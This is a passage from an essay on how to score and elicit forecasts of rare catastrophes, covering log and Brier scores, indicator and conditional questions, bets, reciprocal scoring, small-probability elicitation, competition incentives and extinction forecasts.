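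The main objection to the log score is that one surprise can dominate the record. Suppose forecaster A gives an event 0.1%, forecaster B gives it 1%, and it happens. B gains 2.3 points on A. On ordinary questions, where A gives 80% to what happens and B gives 70%, A gains back 0.13 points each time. A would need 18 such questions to catch up, compared with one under the Brier score.

The objection is partly right in that B deserves some credit, because the surprise is ten times as likely on B's view as on A's. But we can't tell from one event whether A was careless or unlucky, and the penalty may lower A's score for decades. The Brier score avoids this problem only by almost ignoring rare events. It is better to set a minimum forecast, as before, and publish the log score both with and without the largest surprise.

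The log score also gives little weight to skill at rare events in a mixed list of questions. Paleka and colleagues imagine 50 questions with a 50% base rate and 50 with a 5% base rate. One forecaster predicts all the rare events perfectly and says 50% on the rest. Another has no special knowledge of the rare events but does moderately well on the rest. Their average Brier scores are about 0.125 and 0.1, so the second forecaster seems better. If the second forecaster does this by sorting the 50% questions into 82% and 18%, the log scores are 0.35 and 0.34, which still puts the second forecaster slightly ahead. Catastrophe forecasts therefore need to be scored separately from other questions.

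Some scholars would penalise underestimates of an existential risk, one that threatens humanity's survival, more heavily than overestimates. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock oppose this. They think forecasters should report what they believe, and policymakers should allow for the greater harm of a missed catastrophe when they decide what to do. If officials ignore any risk below 1%, they argue, researchers should educate the officials rather than change the forecasts. If forecasts were mixed with warnings, nobody could check a forecaster's calibration.

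### Questions that resolve sooner

Since one event in 25 years provides so little evidence, a reviewer needs other evidence while waiting. An indicator question is about a nearer event that should be more likely if the catastrophe is coming. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock suggest choosing indicators that are closely related to the long-run outcome but not to each other, so that each one adds information. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* describes a similar proposal by Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock, in which early answers help show which of several imagined futures is arriving.

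For example, a pessimist gives a catastrophe a 20% chance and a sceptic gives it 1%. They agree on an indicator that will be settled within five years.

| | Pessimist | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| **Chance of the indicator** | 30% | 5% |
| **Chance of catastrophe if it happens** | 40% | 10% |
| **Chance of catastrophe if it doesn't** | 11.4% | 0.5% |

The last row follows from the others, because the two conditional figures, weighted by the chance of each outcome, must average to the original 20% or 1%. If the indicator happens, the evidence favours the pessimist's forecast of it by 6 to 1, and if it doesn't, the evidence favours the sceptic's by about 1.4 to 1. Both sides have also committed in advance to a new figure for each outcome, which makes the result harder to explain away.

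In *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues tested a way to find short-term questions whose answers could change a long-term forecast. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three skilled generalist forecasters about what would change their estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. The interviews produced 75 questions with exact criteria. One would resolve as yes if, by 2030, AI systems took any of several actions against a country's people, such as imposing an asset freeze that affects at least 1% of the population for over a year.

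Eight forecasters, nearly all official superforecasters, then rated the questions by value of information, which measures how far a forecaster expects the answer to move their estimate. A question scores low if its answer is almost certain in advance, even if a surprising answer would change the estimate a lot. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews scored nine times as high on average as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites. But even the best question overall, which runs to 2050, scored only 6.3% of the maximum, and the best of the popular questions scored 0.3%.

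A question's value here is also based on the forecasters' guesses about how they will react to the answer. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that later research could check whether people change their minds as they said they would, once questions begin to resolve in 2030. The ranking of individual questions may be unreliable because there were only eight raters.

Indicators are more convincing when both sides choose them. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people in two groups, one giving a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 and the other 0.12%. The groups worked together to find questions resolving by 2030 that would most change their estimates. Such questions are useful because seven years without a catastrophe would favour the lower figure by only about 1.02 to 1. But an indicator tests only forecasts of what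 it measures. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, accuracy on early questions was almost unrelated to people's long-range estimates, so both sides must first agree that an indicator is relevant to the long-range forecast.

### Conditional questions and consistency checks

A conditional question asks how likely one event is if another happens. *Conditional Trees* (2024), a set of questions on the public forecasting site Metaculus, pairs the question of whether AI will reduce humanity below 5,000 people before 2100 with four nearer-term indicators. Comparing two people's answers shows whether they disagree about how likely an indicator is or about what would follow from it. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests also putting one's own probabilities into the other person's chain of events to see where the results diverge.

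Conditional forecasts don't show what causes what. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) give the example of forecasting how many Americans would die of COVID-19 with and without a mask mandate. A forecaster who believes that masks save lives might still expect more deaths with the mandate, because governments are more likely to impose mandates when many people are dying. The paper proposes asking forecasters to assume that the policy starts immediately and that everything else stays the same. The same wording would help people who warn of a catastrophe "if nobody acts". Without it, their forecast may also reflect other differences between a world that acts and one that doesn't.

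Without waiting for outcomes, a reviewer can also check whether a forecaster's probabilities are consistent. If someone gives war a 2% chance in each of the next three years, the chance of a war within three years has to be 5.9%, so an answer of 4% is a mistake. A forecaster who gives war somewhere in the world a lower chance than war in one region makes a similar mistake. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock consider these checks especially useful for probabilities close to zero, where outcomes are rare and even careful people give erratic answers.

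The most useful check on a restated forecast is to ask for probabilities over several windows at once, such as 5, 20 and 40 years, and to repeat the question each year. Large swings in the forecast can then be tested against the rule that movement should match the fall in uncertainty. Consistent forecasts can still be wrong, since a forecaster who gives every disaster a 50% chance each year, and compounds correctly, will pass every check for consistency across windows.

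### Bets

A bet gives both sides a reason to be precise about the event and the date. Tetlock and colleagues propose that opposing schools negotiate reputational bets on the issues that divide them, with scorecards that encourage the losers to honour the bets. The stake is credibility, so nobody has to put up money or wait to be paid.

An ordinary bet on a catastrophe doesn't work, because a pessimist who wins may be unable to collect. The sceptic can solve this by paying first. Suppose the sceptic pays $100 now, and the pessimist repays a larger sum in 20 years if no catastrophe has happened. Ignoring interest, a pessimist who believes the chance of catastrophe is 80% sees a 20% chance of having to repay, so should accept any repayment below $500. A sceptic who believes the chance is 5% should accept any repayment above about $105. With interest at 4% a year, both should accept a repayment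 between about $231 and $1,096.

Such a bet shows less than a stated probability does. A pessimist who agrees to repay $300, again without interest, has shown only that they think the probability is above 67%. The sceptic also has to trust the pessimist to have the money in 20 years, when the pessimist expects not to need it. A pessimist who refuses every sum in the range may doubt the forecast or may dislike borrowing.

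### Reciprocal scoring

Reciprocal scoring judges forecasts against other people's forecasts instead of the outcome. Organisers divide skilled forecasters into two separate teams and reward each person for predicting the other team's median forecast. They can announce the results within days, even for a question about 2100. If everyone expects the other team to work hard and report honestly, the best strategy is to estimate the truth, because the other team's forecasts will cluster around it.

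Karger, Monrad and colleagues tested the method in June 2021. They analysed 1,284 online participants' forecasts of ten quantities for 30 June, including COVID-19 cases, share prices, oil prices and the weather. They randomly assigned participants to a group that competed on accuracy, a group that competed to match a panel of superforecasters, or a control group that knew accuracy would not affect its prizes. They also recruited 17 superforecasters, who competed on accuracy. The table gives median errors relative to the control group's average, and lower is better.

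| Group | People | Error of the middle forecast | Error over the full range of forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rewarded for accuracy** | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| **Rewarded for matching the panel** | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| **Control** | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| **Superforecasters** | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

On the main measure, reciprocal scoring did as well as ordinary scoring, and both did better than no incentive. On the other measure, which used each person's forecasts from the 5th to the 95th percentile, reciprocal scoring did slightly but significantly worse. That may matter for catastrophes, which lie at the edges of the range.

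The experiment used only questions that resolved in under four weeks, and none was about an event that might happen once in a century. Participants were also trying to match a panel with proven skill at short-range questions, but no panel has shown such skill on questions about 2100.

In a second study, in the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen accurate forecasters estimated how many American COVID-19 deaths each of 13 policies would prevent. The teams had no contact, but their rankings of the policies for 2020 correlated at 0.83. Yet the forecasters expected 280,000 American deaths in 2020 and 110,212 in 2021. Just under 379,000 Americans died of COVID-19 in 2020, and about 317,000 more had died in 2021 by late September. Forecasters who agree may have read the same articles and made the same mistake.

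Karger, Monrad and colleagues discuss several ways reciprocal scoring could fail. Forecasters asked how many people pandemics will kill in the next century could all settle on an easy answer such as zero, and none would gain by departing from it. The researchers show that one forecaster whom the others know to be hard-working can rule this out. Friends on opposite teams could also agree on their answers. In a survey after the second study, 12 of 19 respondents said they had always reported exactly what they believed, and the other seven said they had sometimes adjusted their answers.

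Another weakness is that someone who has read an important article that nobody else has seen would score better by ignoring it, because the other team won't have taken it into account. Karger, Monrad and colleagues answer that in a team of 50 people, each with a 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%. This works for evidence that anyone could find, but it doesn't help when one person understands a danger that others have read about and dismissed, as happens with some early warnings.

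The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gives a hint of how such scoring might affect estimates. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the participants who were best at predicting other people's views gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. They may have been better judges, or people with less alarming views may just have found it easier to guess what the others thought.

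### Eliciting very small probabilities

All these methods require people to tell a 1% risk from a 0.01% risk, which they find very hard. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock note that people ignore tiny probabilities until someone asks about them, and then overestimate them. They suggest asking forecasters for an amount instead of a probability, such as the death toll they think has a 1% chance of being exceeded. They also suggest giving participants practice in judging probabilities below 1% in simulated worlds.

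Breaking a risk into steps keeps each figure in a range people can handle. If there is a 10% chance that someone attempts an attack in a given year, a 10% chance that it succeeds and a 10% chance that it then spreads, the overall chance is 0.1%. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) does this for AI risks, leaving out steps that AI would hardly change to save effort. Experts estimate each remaining step using IDEA, a four-stage procedure that aims to reduce overconfidence. But errors multiply too, so if experts give double the true figure at each of three steps, the overall estimate is eight times too high. If they overlook another route to the same disaster, the estimate is too low.

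Formal panels are expensive and experts are scarce. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, says that some superforecasters could compete with specialists in certain estimation tasks, but leaves open whether they can usefully estimate a narrow step in a cyberattack. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) examines whether language models could serve as the panel by comparing their estimates with three sets of cybersecurity tests and two panels of human experts. This is a sensible start, but it tests estimates of things that happen often enough to measure, so a good result would not show that the models can judge a one-in-10,000 disaster.

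When a process can be run many times, extrapolating from the results may work better than asking people for forecasts. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) measures how likely each of many queries is to produce a harmful answer, then extrapolates from how the highest of these probabilities grow as the number of queries increases. The cutoff for the top 1% of queries indicates the highest probability to expect among 100 queries, and the cutoff for the top 0.01% indicates the highest to expect among 10,000. Clauset's estimates for very large wars use a similar idea, but he had data on only 95 wars.

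The probabilities of the rarest events remain uncertain even with billions of trials. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) estimates each true probability from about 4.3 billion runs of a model, and warns that giving more weight to the rarest events makes the total score more sensitive to chance. The relative error of an estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of occurrences, so it is up to about 14% for 50 occurrences and up to about 22% for 20. For a crisis that has happened once in 25 years, the error is about as large as the estimated rate itself.

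### Prizes that reward exaggeration

Most forecasting competitions reward a place at the top, so even a proper score doesn't guarantee honest forecasts. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple example with one event and two forecasters. The first believes the event has an 80% chance of happening, and the second believes it has a 90% chance. If both are honest, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which they think has a 20% chance. If the first says 95% instead, they win if the event happens, which they think has an 80% chance. The winner of a 2017 competition to predict basketball results said he had modelled his rivals' likely entries and searched for the submission with the best chance of a prize.

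Sempere and Lawsen simulated a tournament of five questions in which a perfect forecaster faced 30 others. The perfect forecaster finished in the top three 13.5% of the time with honest forecasts, 16.2% with one distorted forecast, and 17.3% with two. After about ten questions, the incentive to distort any single forecast was much smaller.

Adding more questions to a forecasting contest doesn't always make honesty the best strategy. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2025) shows that weak forecasters gain by exaggerating, while a forecaster who is far ahead gains by being too cautious. In its example, a leader who knows that each event has a 90% chance does better to forecast 70% when the others forecast 50%, because this protects the lead. This holds however many events there are. The paper also proves that two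 contestants will be roughly honest if each thinks they could win and is unsure enough of what the other will forecast.

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no competition with a fixed rule for choosing the winner can always make honesty the best strategy. They propose a lottery in which a better score gives a better chance of winning the prize. If the event in their example doesn't happen, the forecaster who said 80% has a 58.5% chance of winning and the other has 41.5%. Over many independent events, a version of the lottery almost always picks the best forecaster. With one catastrophe in several decades, though, it picks the better forecaster only slightly more often than a coin toss would.

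Public attention after a crash works like a competition with one prize, so a forecaster who wants to be famous has an incentive to make an extreme prediction, even if a forecasting website uses a good scoring rule. Competitions also discourage forecasters from explaining their reasoning, since rivals can use it. One leading forecaster gave Sempere and Lawsen this reason for commenting less over time. This matters especially for catastrophe forecasts, because the reasoning is often more useful than the number.

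### Forecasts of extinction

No one would be left to score a correct forecast of human extinction, which also distorts forecasters' incentives. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of extinction is q and states p. The log penalty applies only if people survive, so its expected value is −(1 − q) ln(1 − p). This is lowest when p is zero, for any q below 1. A forecaster who cares only about their later reputation therefore does best by saying that extinction is impossible.

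The steps for scoring a restated forecast work for financial crises, wars and pandemics that leave survivors to score the forecasts, but they cannot correct for the fact that any surviving record would favour the lowest probability of extinction. A reviewer can still score forecasts of smaller disasters and indicators, check the probabilities for consistency, and reward forecasters now for predicting each other's forecasts. The reviewer should list the extinction forecast separately and mark it as untested, even after a century without a catastrophe.
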